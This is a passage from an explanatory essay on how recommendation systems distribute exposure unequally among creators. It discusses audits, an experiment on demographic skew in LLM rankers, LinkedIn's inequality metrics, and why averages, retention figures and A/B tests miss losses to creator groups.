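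They found 64,853 such sets in 250 feeds. Most consisted of news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings. In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was missing. In 6.8%, one copy reached the top ten while another was missing. On average, the better-placed copy received 66% of a set's total exposure.

These figures don't establish unfairness by themselves. A sensible feed might show only one copy of a headline to avoid repetition, but it matters whose copy it shows. Wang and Singhal compared authors whom a feed had listed before with authors it had never listed during the recordings. They measured exposure by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. Authors new to a feed received 0.061 less for the same text, roughly the difference between sixteenth place and not appearing at all. Adjusting for which copy arrived first reduced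 the gap only to 0.049, so dropping later duplicates cannot account for most of it.

In the 6,768 sets that paired a newcomer with an author the feed had listed before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Newcomers did little better when they had more followers than the other author, ranking lower in 74% of those 746 comparisons. Wang and Singhal also tested 304 features of the posts, such as whether they had an image or were replies, and found no significant association with exposure. The newcomers' disadvantage remained when Wang and Singhal excluded any one feed, and when they excluded the author who had posted the most duplicates.

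Feedback would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. Most of the feeds' algorithms are not public. If an operator admits posts only from a list of trusted accounts, familiar authors will always fill the feed, even if engagement has no effect on what it shows. Wang and Singhal may also have counted some authors as new who had appeared before the recordings began.

The audit did not measure demographic groups, so it cannot show whether women, Black authors or any other group lost exposure. If members of some group joined Bluesky later than other people, a penalty for newcomers would affect them more often, but someone would have to check whether they did.

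### Proxies

A company that wants to avoid discrimination may withhold its users' race and gender from the ranking model. The model then can't use those fields directly, but it can still use proxies such as topic, writing style and follower count, which correlate with group membership and are needed for ranking.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how far proxies alone can skew a ranking, using 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, gender, race and six other characteristics in a survey. The survey data is an advantage because most audits have to guess these characteristics from an author's name or writing style, and the ranking model may be responding to the same clues.

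Three language models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly chose ten posts from sets of 100. Pagan and colleagues varied the objective in six ways, asking for instance for posts that were popular, informative or likely to cause debate, or simply asking for a ranking. They also gave the models five levels of information:

- the text alone;
- the text and facts about the author's account, such as follower count;
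- the text and the post's likes and reposts;
- the text and both kinds of platform data;
- all of this and the author's survey answers.

That makes 90 combinations, and each combination went through the same 100 sets of posts.

Given only the text, the models tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues. Under the plain instruction to rank the posts, the share about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among rejected ones. These topics accounted for 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over. A model that favors these topics will therefore tend to choose older authors, even if it has no information about their age.

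The table shows each group's resulting skew, which is its share of the chosen posts minus its share of the rejected ones. The last column shows whether the association remained statistically significant after Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, sentiment and other measured features of the text.

| Authors | Skew from text alone, in percentage points | After controlling for content |
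|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 | Significant in all three models |
| Aged 25 to 34 | −2.7 | Significant in all three models |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model | Significant in Claude only |
| Men compared with women | Claude and Gemini favoured men; GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women | Smaller, but significant in all three models |
| Politically left | +3.8 | Significant in all three models |
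| Politically centrist | −4.9 | Significant in two models |

Black people made up only 8.6% of the authors. If they wrote a similar share of the posts, the average skew across the models, −2.1 percentage points, would give them over a fifth fewer places than a random choice would. The skew towards men depended heavily on the objective. It was near zero when the models looked for popular or engaging posts, and 11.5 points when they looked for posts that would generate debate.

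Content explained part of these differences. Without controls for content, 78 associations between a model's choices and a demographic category were statistically significant. Adding the controls reduced the median association by 32.8%. Twenty-five associations lost significance and three changed direction. The remaining differences may come from features of language that Pagan and colleagues did not measure, or from the models inferring an author's identity without being given it.

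The models showed little sign of being able to name an author's identity on request. When asked to infer race from a post, Claude was right 79% of the time, but the panel was 79% white, and Claude recognized only 17% of the Black authors. The other two models usually refused to guess. A model might still use information in ranking that it doesn't report when asked, so these results don't show whether identity affected the rankings.

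Engagement data was another source of unequal visibility. When the models had access to likes and reposts, the average number of likes on the posts they chose rose from 2.8 to 7.8, and their authors' average follower count rose from about 57,000 to 116,000. A few very large accounts inflate both follower averages, since the median author had 133 followers. Most demographic skews also grew, though older authors lost some of their advantage. When the objective was engagement, platform data contributed 58% of the total skew and text only 29%. The ranking therefore reproduces whatever inequality produced the likes, which connects the problem of proxies to that of feedback.

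Telling the models who the authors were made little further difference. For five of the six objectives, the survey answers contributed less to the skew than either the text or the platform data. LinkedIn has said that its ranking does not use gender, and these results show how that could be true of a system that still gives men and women unequal exposure. They don't show that identity never matters, because Pagan and colleagues disclosed it only after the models had all the other information, which may have left less for it to change.

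The experiment did not test a deployed feed. The models ranked fixed sets of posts without personalization, viewing history or an earlier filtering stage, any of which could increase or reduce the skews. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones that may rank posts differently. The panel was older and more centrist than Twitter's users, and some groups were very small, with only 17 Asian authors. The skews also differed between the three models, so any one of them may not hold for language models in general. The finding that a model can favour some groups on the basis of text alone is likely to last longest.

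### Viewers who favour some groups

Unlike the models in that experiment, most recommendation systems have an audience and learn from its behaviour. If viewers treat groups differently, accurate predictions of viewers' behaviour will also differ by group.

A field experiment on LinkedIn shows how this difference can arise. Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024), in *LinkedOut?*, created more than 400 fictitious profiles of young men who had recently graduated in business. They signalled race only through AI-generated photographs, and paired each profile with one of the other race that had an equivalent CV. About 20,000 users each received two connection requests four weeks apart, one from a Black profile and one from a white profile. Users accepted 23% of the requests from Black profiles and 26% of those from white profiles.

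A system trained on these responses would correctly predict that the Black profiles are three percentage points less likely to be accepted, the same gap as between the men and women on the job site. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the whole difference in their example could arise if 3% of employers were biased against women. Without that bias, men and women would tie, each with a mean exposure of about 0.55. A few prejudiced employers would therefore have reduced the women's exposure to all employers by about 29%, from 0.55 to 0.39.

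Ranking on predictions can enlarge a bias even before sorting turns it into differences in position. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) explains that a post's click rate depends on many things a system can't predict, such as how funny the post is. The system's estimates leave out this variation, so a small difference between groups accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

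Suppose viewers click on posts by their own group one percentage point more often on average. Other differences in click rate between posts are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point for those the system can predict and five points for those it can't. If the system ranked posts by their true click rates, a post from the viewer's own group would outrank a post from another group in about 56% of random pairs. If it ranked them by its predictions, this would happen in about 76% of pairs.

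Agan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 753 white men chose films that strangers appeared to recommend. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested their race and sex. The men's choices showed no statistically significant preference for their own group, but algorithms trained on those choices ranked films between 1.9 and 3.3 places higher when the stranger's name suggested that group.

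### The objection that the system only reflects its audience

A company might answer that its system has no built-in preference among creators and simply shows viewers the ones they prefer, so any complaint about the result is really about the public's preferences.

This is partly true. The LinkedIn users decided which requests to accept, and no ranking algorithm made them treat the twins differently. An audience's preferences can also determine which group a recommender favours. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) studied collaborative filtering, which recommends to each person what people with similar histories have liked. It simulated an "upside down" world in which listeners strongly preferred female artists, and the recommendations favoured women instead. But the algorithm exaggerated the listeners' preference in that world too.

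If exposure on the job site were proportional to the share of employers who found each applicant suitable, the women would get 4% less than the men, but they get 45% less. Even if employers' opinions were entirely fair, they would explain only about a tenth of this gap, and the rest comes from the decision to sort. In Holzleitner and colleagues' simulation, users chose at random from their lists, so the growing concentration on popular items cannot have reflected any preference among the items they were shown.

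The objection also cannot explain the skews that Pagan and colleagues found from text alone, because the models had no audience whose preferences they could reflect. They may have absorbed preferences from their training text, but those are not the preferences of a particular feed's audience. The Bluesky result is more ambiguous because subscribers might prefer familiar authors, although it is hard to see why they would care who posted a football score.

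Agan and colleagues compared two measures of preference on Facebook, what people did and what they said they wanted. They asked 662 users in the United States to share their screens and rate posts near the top of their feeds, from "can skip" to "definitely want to". The feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user had rated equally. A smaller study in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a gap of 1.11 places. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, showed no detectable gap in either country.

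Agan and colleagues attribute this contrast to speed. People scroll and react to posts with little thought but consider more carefully whom to add as a friend, and prejudice has more influence on quick decisions. In their first film experiment, with 981 people, those who had to hurry favoured their own group by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those who did not. The experiment with white men did not reproduce this difference in people's choices, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Facebook's two tools also differ in many ways besides speed. The gap could also arise because same-race friends are closer friends, although it remained when the researchers excluded family members.

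Agan and colleagues compared three figures for 104 of the American users. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The feed therefore showed people more posts from their own group than they said they wanted. It was less skewed than their reactions and comments, but people can react only to posts they have seen, so the last figure already includes the effect of the ranking. These data describe Facebook before 2023.

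The way a company records opinions can also affect them. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, written by the researchers who ran the study, describes a home-services platform that replaced five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down. Under the star system, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned, because pay depended partly on ratings. After the change, the researchers found no racial gap in ratings or income. The data covered only men on one platform, and a before-and-after comparison can miss other changes, but the researchers' online experiments supported the same conclusion. Customers probably still preferred white workers, but the new scale made a slight prejudice harder to express in a rating.

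Recommendation systems pool data from many viewers to predict what each will do, so Agan and colleagues warn that one person's bias can affect another's feed. A viewer with no preference between Black and white creators may still see fewer Black creators because of how other people behaved. Telling that viewer that the feed reflects its audience would be accurate in a sense but inadequate, because the audience includes those other people.

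A company can measure the part that the objection explains. It could show items in random positions to a small share of viewers, much as Chan and colleagues rotated posts, and compare how often people act on each group's items at equal exposure. Any remaining difference would come from the viewers or from real differences between the items. It might still be harmful, since a feed that reproduces its viewers' contempt for a group is demeaning even if the contempt began with the viewers. The objection is much more convincing when viewers have made a deliberate choice. If someone asks for Finnish music and the app plays mostly Finnish musicians, the American musicians it leaves out have little reason to complain.

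## Why averages over viewers hide who is shown

Sorting, feedback and proxies can move exposure from one group of creators to another without much change in what viewers do. A company that watches only its viewers may therefore fail to notice. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unequal visibility is a fact about how a system distributes exposure among creators.
2. Dashboard numbers are mostly averages over viewers, or over their visits and impressions.
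3. Many different distributions of exposure among creators give the same average.
4. So nobody can tell from the average alone which distribution the system has produced.

The first premise follows from the definition of exposure, and the second from the contents of a typical dashboard. The third needs a demonstration.

### What leaves an average unchanged

The click rate over n impressions is

click rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

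where each c is 1 if the impression led to a click and 0 if it did not. Like the formula for offline accuracy, this one has no term for who made the item. Sorting the same impressions by group of creator gives an equivalent formula:

click rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Here each s is one group's share of the impressions, and each r is the click rate on that group's items.

Suppose three groups of creators have items with click rates of 12%, 10% and 8%. If each group gets a third of the impressions, the overall click rate is 10%. It is also 10% if the middle group gets every impression, or if the middle group gets none and the others get half each. When all groups have the same click rate, every possible split gives the same average. The average also stays the same if one creator takes all of a group's impressions, provided that creator's click rate matches the rest of the group's. The same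 reasoning applies to session time.

The one exception is when there are only two groups of creators and a manager knows their click rates, which are different and constant. The manager can then work out each group's share of recommendations from the overall rate. But to know those rates, the manager must already have sorted the data by creator.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed produces 1,000,000 impressions, half for creators in group A and half for creators in group B. Viewers click on 10.2% of A's items and 10.0% of B's. A new ranking model then gives A 80% of the impressions.

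| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's impressions | 500,000 | 800,000 | +60% |
| B's impressions | 500,000 | 200,000 | −60% |
| Clicks on A's items | 51,000 | 81,600 | +60% |
| Clicks on B's items | 50,000 | 20,000 | −60% |
| All clicks | 101,000 | 101,600 | +0.6% |

A normal dashboard would show only the last row, which records an improvement. A 0.6% gain is large for this industry, where platforms can detect far smaller ones. The manager would have good reason to launch the new model, even though B lost 500 impressions for every extra click the company gained.

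The click rates would probably not stay constant, because viewers might tire of A's items as they saw more of them. If A's click rate slipped to 10.125%, total clicks would stay at 101,000 and the manager would see no change. If it fell to 10.0%, clicks would drop by 1% and the manager might cancel the launch. Canceling would protect B only by luck, since the decision would depend on how viewers reacted to A.

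### Uncertainty, subgroups and people left out

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish three things an average can hide: uncertainty in the result, differences between subgroups, and what happens to people left out of the calculation.

Whether the team detects the 0.6% gain depends on the size of the test. Suppose the company tried both models on a million impressions each, with independent clicks. The difference of 600 clicks would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily explain, so the team would report no significant change. With ten million impressions each, the same percentage gain would be about 4.5 standard errors, and the team would report a clear success, although B would lose 60% of its exposure in both cases.

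To show what averages hide about subgroups, Ekstrand and colleagues tested two film recommenders on 1,500 users. The proposed algorithm had a mean accuracy score of 0.061, against 0.057 for the existing one, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The existing algorithm gave women noticeably worse recommendations than men, and the new one closed that gap, mainly by improving women's recommendations. A team that looked only at the average might have rejected the new algorithm without seeing this benefit. When the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits of the data, the overall improvement was unstable, but the narrower gender gap persisted. The average also hid that about 30% of users got worse recommendations from the new algorithm.

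The accuracy scores did not measure how much exposure each film received. Ekstrand and colleagues calculated this separately and found that the new algorithm spread exposure much more evenly among films and brought each genre's exposure closer to its share of the catalogue. This was an illustration with default settings, and film genres are not social groups, but the same calculation would work for creators grouped by gender.

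Of the three problems, omission is the most serious for creators. Larger samples reduce uncertainty, and a breakdown by type of viewer reveals differences between viewers. Neither helps with omission, because a company could know every viewer's click rate exactly and still not know whose items those viewers had seen.

### LinkedIn's inequality tests

LinkedIn has published unusually detailed accounts of its attempts to find differences between users that averages hide. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website with ten users who each visit once a day. A new feature doubles total visits. The average is now two visits per user, whether everybody's visits doubled or some people's more than quadrupled while others came less often.

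To tell such cases apart, LinkedIn used the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality between countries. For n people with values x₁ to xₙ and a mean of x̄, the index is

A = 1 − [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄

The index is 0 when everybody has the same value, and it rises with inequality. The number ε, which cannot be 1 in this formula, represents how much the person using the index dislikes inequality. If ε is 0.5, one averages the square roots of the values, squares that average, divides the result by the ordinary mean of the values, and subtracts this ratio from 1.

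Suppose the new feature makes five of the ten users visit four times a day, while the other five stop coming. The square roots of their daily visits are 2 and 0, which average 1, and the square of that average is also 1. Dividing this by the mean of 2 visits and subtracting the result from 1 gives an index of 0.5. If all ten users visited twice a day, the index would be 0.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues treat the index as a discount on the total. A manager with an ε of 0.5 would value the 20 unequally distributed visits at 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10, the number the site had before. That manager would see no improvement from the feature, even though it doubled the average.

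To choose ε, LinkedIn asked decision-makers to imagine running a company with a million sessions a week, where half of the users account for 95% of the sessions. Engineers could reduce that share to 70%, but the total would fall. The lowest total that a person would accept determines their ε. Someone who would accept as few as about 749,000 sessions has an ε of 0.5 under the formula.

Every month LinkedIn calculated how each of its A/B tests had affected the index. A central team picked the experiments with the largest effects in either direction and met the engineers responsible. If a change had increased inequality, the team usually recommended finding out which users had gained and which had lost. Kahn (2020) reported in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* that product managers had to consider the results but could launch anyway. For instance, they might keep a change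 that helped influencers at the expense of poorly connected members.

LinkedIn also estimated each change's effect on inequality across the whole site, because a test on selected members can give a misleading result. A feature offered only to moderately and very active members might bring those two groups closer together while leaving inactive members further behind both.

After analysing thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes with no average effect often did affect inequality. In one case, LinkedIn promoted a feature and found no average harm to the rest of the site, but engagement became more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled the promotion. Improvements in speed and reliability helped the least active members most, perhaps because more of them had slow devices and connections. Engineers often had not intended these effects, good or bad.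 The researchers do not report what proportion of apparently neutral changes had such effects.

*Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) described a later system that compared named groups, such as men and women. It calculated the average of a metric for each group, then divided each average by the sum of the averages to get that group's share. With two groups, the measure is the square of the difference between their shares. If men view an average of six jobs and women four, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the measure is 0.2² = 0.04. It is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when only one group has any activity. LinkedIn's software sent an alert when an experiment changed this measure sharply.

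One alert concerned a 2021 programme of more than 100 experiments aimed at making members visit more often. LinkedIn withheld the changes from 2% of members for comparison. Between 22 October and 7 November, average job views and page views were higher among members who received the changes, but the gap between men and women had widened. Among previously inactive members, men responded more strongly to the changes and women appeared to visit less. By January 2022 the average gains were larger and the effect on the gender gap had faded, although the estimates were still in the same direction. Friedberg and colleagues caution that men and women may behave differently for reasons outside LinkedIn. Even so, this is good evidence from a live product that an average can rise while a gap between groups grows.

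It is unclear whether LinkedIn still runs these tests. It does not appear to have published results from them since the 2022 paper, and Saint-Jacques had moved to Apple by then. Code Maven's *LinkedIn*, a list of the company's open-source projects, dates the inequality code to 26 May 2020 and several other projects to 2024. But LinkedIn could have kept developing a private version.

### What those tests would miss about creators

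Nearly all of LinkedIn's published results are about what members did, such as visiting the site, viewing pages or applying for jobs. If a new ranking halved the number of people who see women's posts, but women kept visiting and posting as often as before, an index of visits or posts would stay the same.

The method can also be applied to who or what is shown. LinkedIn's Instant Job Notifications told job seekers about suitable vacancies within minutes of their being posted. The feature reduced inequality in members' engagement. It also reduced inequality between job adverts, because adverts that had attracted very few applications began to get more. Saint-Jacques and colleagues also mention experiments that redistribute attention in the feed as a possible use of the index.

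Either of LinkedIn's measures would detect the shift in the worked example if the company applied it to creators' impressions. Suppose groups A and B have 100 creators each, and everyone within a group gets the same number of impressions. Moving from an equal split of impressions between the groups to an 80/20 split raises the Atkinson index (ε = 0.5) from 0 to 0.1 and the group measure from 0 to 0.36.

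Real creators in the same group get very different numbers of impressions, which makes the Atkinson index less sensitive to a shift between groups. If inequality within each group already puts the index at 0.90, the same shift raises it only to 0.91. The group measure avoids this weakness because it compares the groups' averages.

If a feed went from 80/20 in A's favour to 80/20 in B's favour, neither measure would change, although A would have lost three quarters of its exposure. The Atkinson index doesn't use group labels. That made it practical for LinkedIn, which told Kahn that it had no data on many protected characteristics, including ethnicity and religion. Twitter researchers proposed using measures of income inequality for the same reason (Lazovich, 2022). The Gini coefficient, the best known of these measures, doesn't show who has lost exposure either.

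LinkedIn has since described a check that does cover creators. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) separates viewers, who should all get an acceptable standard of service, from the people the system recommends, including those who post in the feed. The default test for the people recommended is predictive parity, meaning that among people with the same predicted score, the real outcome should be equally common in every group. On "People Also Viewed", which suggests other profiles to look at, women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women.

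Predictive parity would not detect the problem in the worked example. If the model predicts click rates of 10.2% for A and 10.0% for B, and viewers click at those rates, its predictions are equally accurate for both groups. The company can pass the test and still give A 80% of the impressions. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that predictive parity can preserve the status quo. They call this a conscious choice and leave unequal outcomes to be addressed through separate product changes, such as reserving part of the screen for underrepresented people.

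### Splitting the dashboard by group

Instead of relying on a single average, companies can split a number by country, device or age, as LinkedIn's ranking team split its results by how active members were. This is a good answer to the complaint about subgroups of viewers, but whether it helps creators depends on which number the company splits, and how.

Splitting by viewer would not reveal B's loss. If men and women have the same tastes, the dashboard would show clicks rising 0.6% for both. Splitting the click rate by creator would not reveal it either, because the rates would be 10.2% for A and 10.0% for B both before and after the change. B's click rate might even rise, if the new model dropped B's least popular items first. The manager would have to look at B's total impressions, or its share of all impressions, and neither is a breakdown of an average already on the dashboard.

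A company that knows which group each creator belongs to can easily calculate this number, because its logs can link every impression to a creator's account. The objection is right that companies could measure unequal visibility, but the usual numbers do not measure it.

Outsiders find it harder to establish what companies do in practice. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 engineers and researchers who built recommendation systems at seven large technology companies. All of them did some work on fairness. Before building a model, they guessed where the training data might be unfair and devised measures to check. They then searched the model's results by hand for problems, and kept searching with real users' data after the model went live. A typical project produced more than five new measures, because published ones seldom fitted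 and earlier teams had documented theirs poorly.

All 11 interviewees spent 10% of their time or less on fairness. They treated downtime, but not unfairness, as an emergency, and one said that improving "important" metrics had more impact. Some also feared making the product worse. One said of using researchers' methods on a live system, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster." Every company had a dedicated fairness team, but it typically joined only once a model was in online testing, and most interviewees could decide whether to follow its advice.

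The number of possible groups was another obstacle. One interviewee described having "thousands of groups to consider", and another said that most of the training data was too sparse to enforce fairness between them. Two genders, six age bands, seven ethnic groups and 50 countries already make 4,200 combinations. A company that tested each for a change in exposure at the usual 5% threshold could expect about 210 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

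Stricter thresholds help, but the choice of measure matters too. Friedberg and colleagues simulated batches of 1,000 A/B tests in which each change had a 5% chance of affecting two groups differently. Comparing the two groups' gains raised an alert in 24.2% of cases, even with a strict correction for the number of tests. Their own measure raised alerts in 3.9% of cases, with no false alarms, but missed about a quarter of the real differences. A company can also start with a few large groups. In the worked example, a single row for B's impressions would have been enough.

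These interviews cannot show how common such obstacles are, because the sample was small, people who care about fairness may have been more willing to take part, and practices may have changed since 2022. But other research has found similar obstacles. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) draws on five studies with more than 100 people, including staff at Spotify and the lending site Kiva, and concludes that commercial incentives and constraints limit what practitioners can do about fairness.

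The interviewees also lacked rules for acting on what they found. They praised their companies' legal teams for giving clear instructions, and several wanted equally clear rules on fairness. Without them, a manager who could see B's 60% loss beside the 0.6% gain in clicks would still have to decide whether the loss was large enough to stop the launch.

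## Why retention and A/B tests miss the people being ranked

A company that doesn't count impressions by group of creator might still expect to hear about a problem when people leave. Its managers already watch retention, and retention seems a better judge than clicks because it reflects what people do after they have had time to think. The case for relying on it has four premises:

1. People notice when a ranking harms them.
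2. Those who notice leave.
3. Their leaving lowers retention.
4. The company traces the fall to the ranking.

Sometimes all four are true. If a launch fills people's feeds with insults to their religion, they will notice at once and many may delete the app, which a two-week A/B test will probably detect. The argument is much weaker when a group of creators loses exposure.

### Who notices, and who leaves

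Viewers see only their own recommendations. Someone who enjoys physics videos can't tell that women made 30% of the physics videos available, because the app doesn't show which videos it left out. The people depicted in a video may never have opened the app.

Creators have more information, but it is incomplete. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users and over 10 million creators. Watch time is a crucial sign of viewers' satisfaction, but creators can't see it, so likes and comments affect them more. A creator whose likes fall may not know whether the app showed her video to fewer people or viewers liked it less. To learn that her whole group had lost exposure, she would have to compare figures with many other creators.

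Creators who do notice may stay anyway, because they can't take their audience to another app or because no other app has an audience for their work. Two live experiments suggest that creators react weakly to changes in exposure, at least at first. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Snap that limited some creators' new or little-known posts to a tenth of viewers. Such posts received 32.1% less viewing time than those of a comparison group, but the creators submitted only 2.4% fewer posts. In a smaller test group, viewing time on such posts was 46.3% lower and creators submitted 3.6% fewer posts. At Kwai, Chen and colleagues found that each 1% rise in the number of new videos reaching a set number of impressions went with a 0.13% rise in the number of people posting each day.

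Both experiments lasted two months or less, and people may take longer than that to give up. The Snap figures also leave out established posts, so the creators' total losses may have been smaller. Still, harm to creators could continue for a long time before it showed up in retention.

Some creators stop posting but keep watching, and retention metrics do not detect the change. When Bakhshi and colleagues studied next-day retention at Meta, they counted users as retained if they watched more than a low threshold of recommended videos. A woman who gives up making physics videos but watches other people's every evening would count as retained.

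### How departures can raise retention

Even when people in a small group leave, overall retention barely changes. Suppose a group makes up 1% of an app's users, and its monthly retention falls from 90% to 60% while everyone else's stays at 90%. The app's overall retention falls to 89.7%. A large A/B test could detect a difference of that size, but on a dashboard it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a holiday or an advertising campaign.

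Over several months, the departures can even make retention rise. Suppose an app has 900 users in a majority group, 90% of whom stay each month, and 100 in a minority group, 60% of whom stay each month. Nobody joins, and the service does not change.

| Month | Majority at start | Minority at start | Minority's share | Users left at end | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 870 | 87.0% |
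| 2 | 810 | 60 | 6.9% | 765 | 87.9% |
| 3 | 729 | 36 | 4.7% | 678 | 88.6% |

Overall retention rises because the people most likely to leave make up less of the total each month. It approaches 90% as the minority disappears. Even if the service got worse for the minority and only 50% of them stayed in the second month, overall retention would still rise, to 87.2%.

In this example, a count of users would reveal the loss, but new users can hide it. If 120 majority users and 10 minority users joined every month, the total would grow from 1,000 to about 1,023 in three months and retention would still rise, even though the minority shrank from 100 to 41.

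The example keeps each group's retention fixed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a general model in which retention depends on how well the system serves each group. The number of users expected in group k in the next round is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the group's current expected number of users, Rₖ(t) is its average loss (how badly the system's predictions serve it), ν is the share of people who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the company retrains its system on data from current users to minimize their average loss. A group that has shrunk counts for less in that average, so the new system may serve it worse, and more of its members leave.

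This can happen even to groups that start out equal. Suppose a product has one setting for everyone, half the users want it at −1, and the other half want it at +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their preference, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). The setting with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1 and keeps 37% of each group. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the setting with the lowest average loss moves towards its preference. Its members become more likely to stay and the others less likely, so the imbalance grows by about 10% a round at first.

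Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification system with two groups of equal size. In most runs, its accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds. They then tested text autocompletion with 1,000 online workers, who copied tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. A training method that gave more weight to users with high losses raised the median share of the African-American English group who would keep using it from 0.70 to 0.85. The researchers only simulated the repeated departures, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

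The model assumes that people decide independently, that they leave more often as their own loss rises, that every group reacts to loss in the same way, and that newcomers arrive at a steady rate. These assumptions suit creators less well than viewers who can easily switch to another app. If creators have nowhere else to go, ν is almost flat, so their numbers barely change however little exposure they get. If the app gets a bad name within a group, bₖ may fall, and the group will shrink because fewer people join. Retention does not measure this drop because it counts only people who had already joined.

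Gradual losses are also hard to trace to a cause. At Kwai, a new system increased the number of people posting each day by 2.9%, but the effect took 21 days to build up. Chen and colleagues had found that individual seven-day experiments were too short to show such changes reliably, so they judged the experiments by exposure instead. Losses can also accumulate across launches. Ten launches that each cut a group's exposure by 5% would together cut it by 40%, although none would look alarming alone.

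### A test with no untreated creators

A/B tests usually randomize viewers, which makes it hard to trace effects on creators to their cause. Suppose half the viewers get a new ranking that cuts group B's exposure by 60%. A creator in B who used to get an exposure of 1,000 a day from each half now gets 1,000 from viewers with the old ranking and 400 from viewers with the new one, a loss of 30%. Every other creator in B also loses 30%, so none of them can serve as a control. If the company tested the ranking on only 1% of viewers, each creator in B would lose 0.6%, and the full loss would come only after launch.

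Comparing retention between the two arms of the test doesn't help. Creators are usually viewers as well, and random assignment puts about half of them in each arm. Creators in both arms have lost the same 30% of their exposure, so about as many will quit from each. Retention therefore falls equally in both arms, and the test shows no difference.

Counting the test's impressions by creator group would reveal the cut, since B's exposure was 60% lower in one arm than in the other. Twitter researchers used a long-running holdout in a similar way. But this count measures only how the ranking changed creators' exposure, and a separate experiment is needed to establish how creators respond.

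An A/B test can also get the measured difference wrong, because its two arms usually share a recommendation system that learns from both. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some users received more recently published content. Their behaviour produced training data about that content, which could also change what the control group saw. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports another field experiment with pooled training data. If the control group's recommendations become more like those of the new policy, the measured difference shrinks, so the paper treats its estimates as lower bounds.

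Competition for the same customers can instead make a test overstate an effect. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites a simulation in which tests of search algorithms overstated the true effect by over 100%. An auditor therefore can't assume interference makes every estimate too small.

### Randomizing creators instead

A simple A/B test that applies a new ranking to some creators and not others can't reliably show how the ranking will affect them after launch. *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces* (Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using Facebook Marketplace, where people sell goods to one another. Suppose Facebook picks a random 1% of sellers and boosts the items of the new sellers among them. Those items rise above almost everyone else's. After the launch, every new seller gets the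 boost, so they compete with one another and each benefits less than the test indicated.

Ha-Thuc and colleagues' solution is to rank all the items twice for each request, once with the old model and once with the new. Items from treated sellers take their positions from the new model's ranking, items from control sellers take theirs from the old model's, and all other items fill the remaining places. Sometimes two items need the same place, but this is rare when each group contains 1% of sellers, because the chance that the top ten contains items from both groups is about 0.9%.

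Facebook tested a rule for new sellers who had received no messages in the past 24 hours. The rule took up to four of their items from the top 40 and placed them third to sixth. The share of sellers who received at least one message on a given day rose by about 2.5%. Midway through the experiment, Facebook launched the rule to the other 98% of sellers, and the difference between the test groups did not change significantly. This is strong evidence that the experiment's design had removed the exaggeration.

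The rule had no significant effect on the number of messages, whether the researchers randomized buyers or sellers. A dashboard that counted messages would have shown no significant change, even though more sellers were hearing from buyers. A change that concentrated messages on fewer sellers could be just as hard to see.

This design needs a great many sellers and a second ranking for every request. Wang and Ba (2023) warn in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* that samples of 1% would give many smaller platforms too little statistical power. Experiments on creators often have less power than experiments on viewers, because viewers greatly outnumber creators. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that lower power on one side of a marketplace slows improvements for that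 side.

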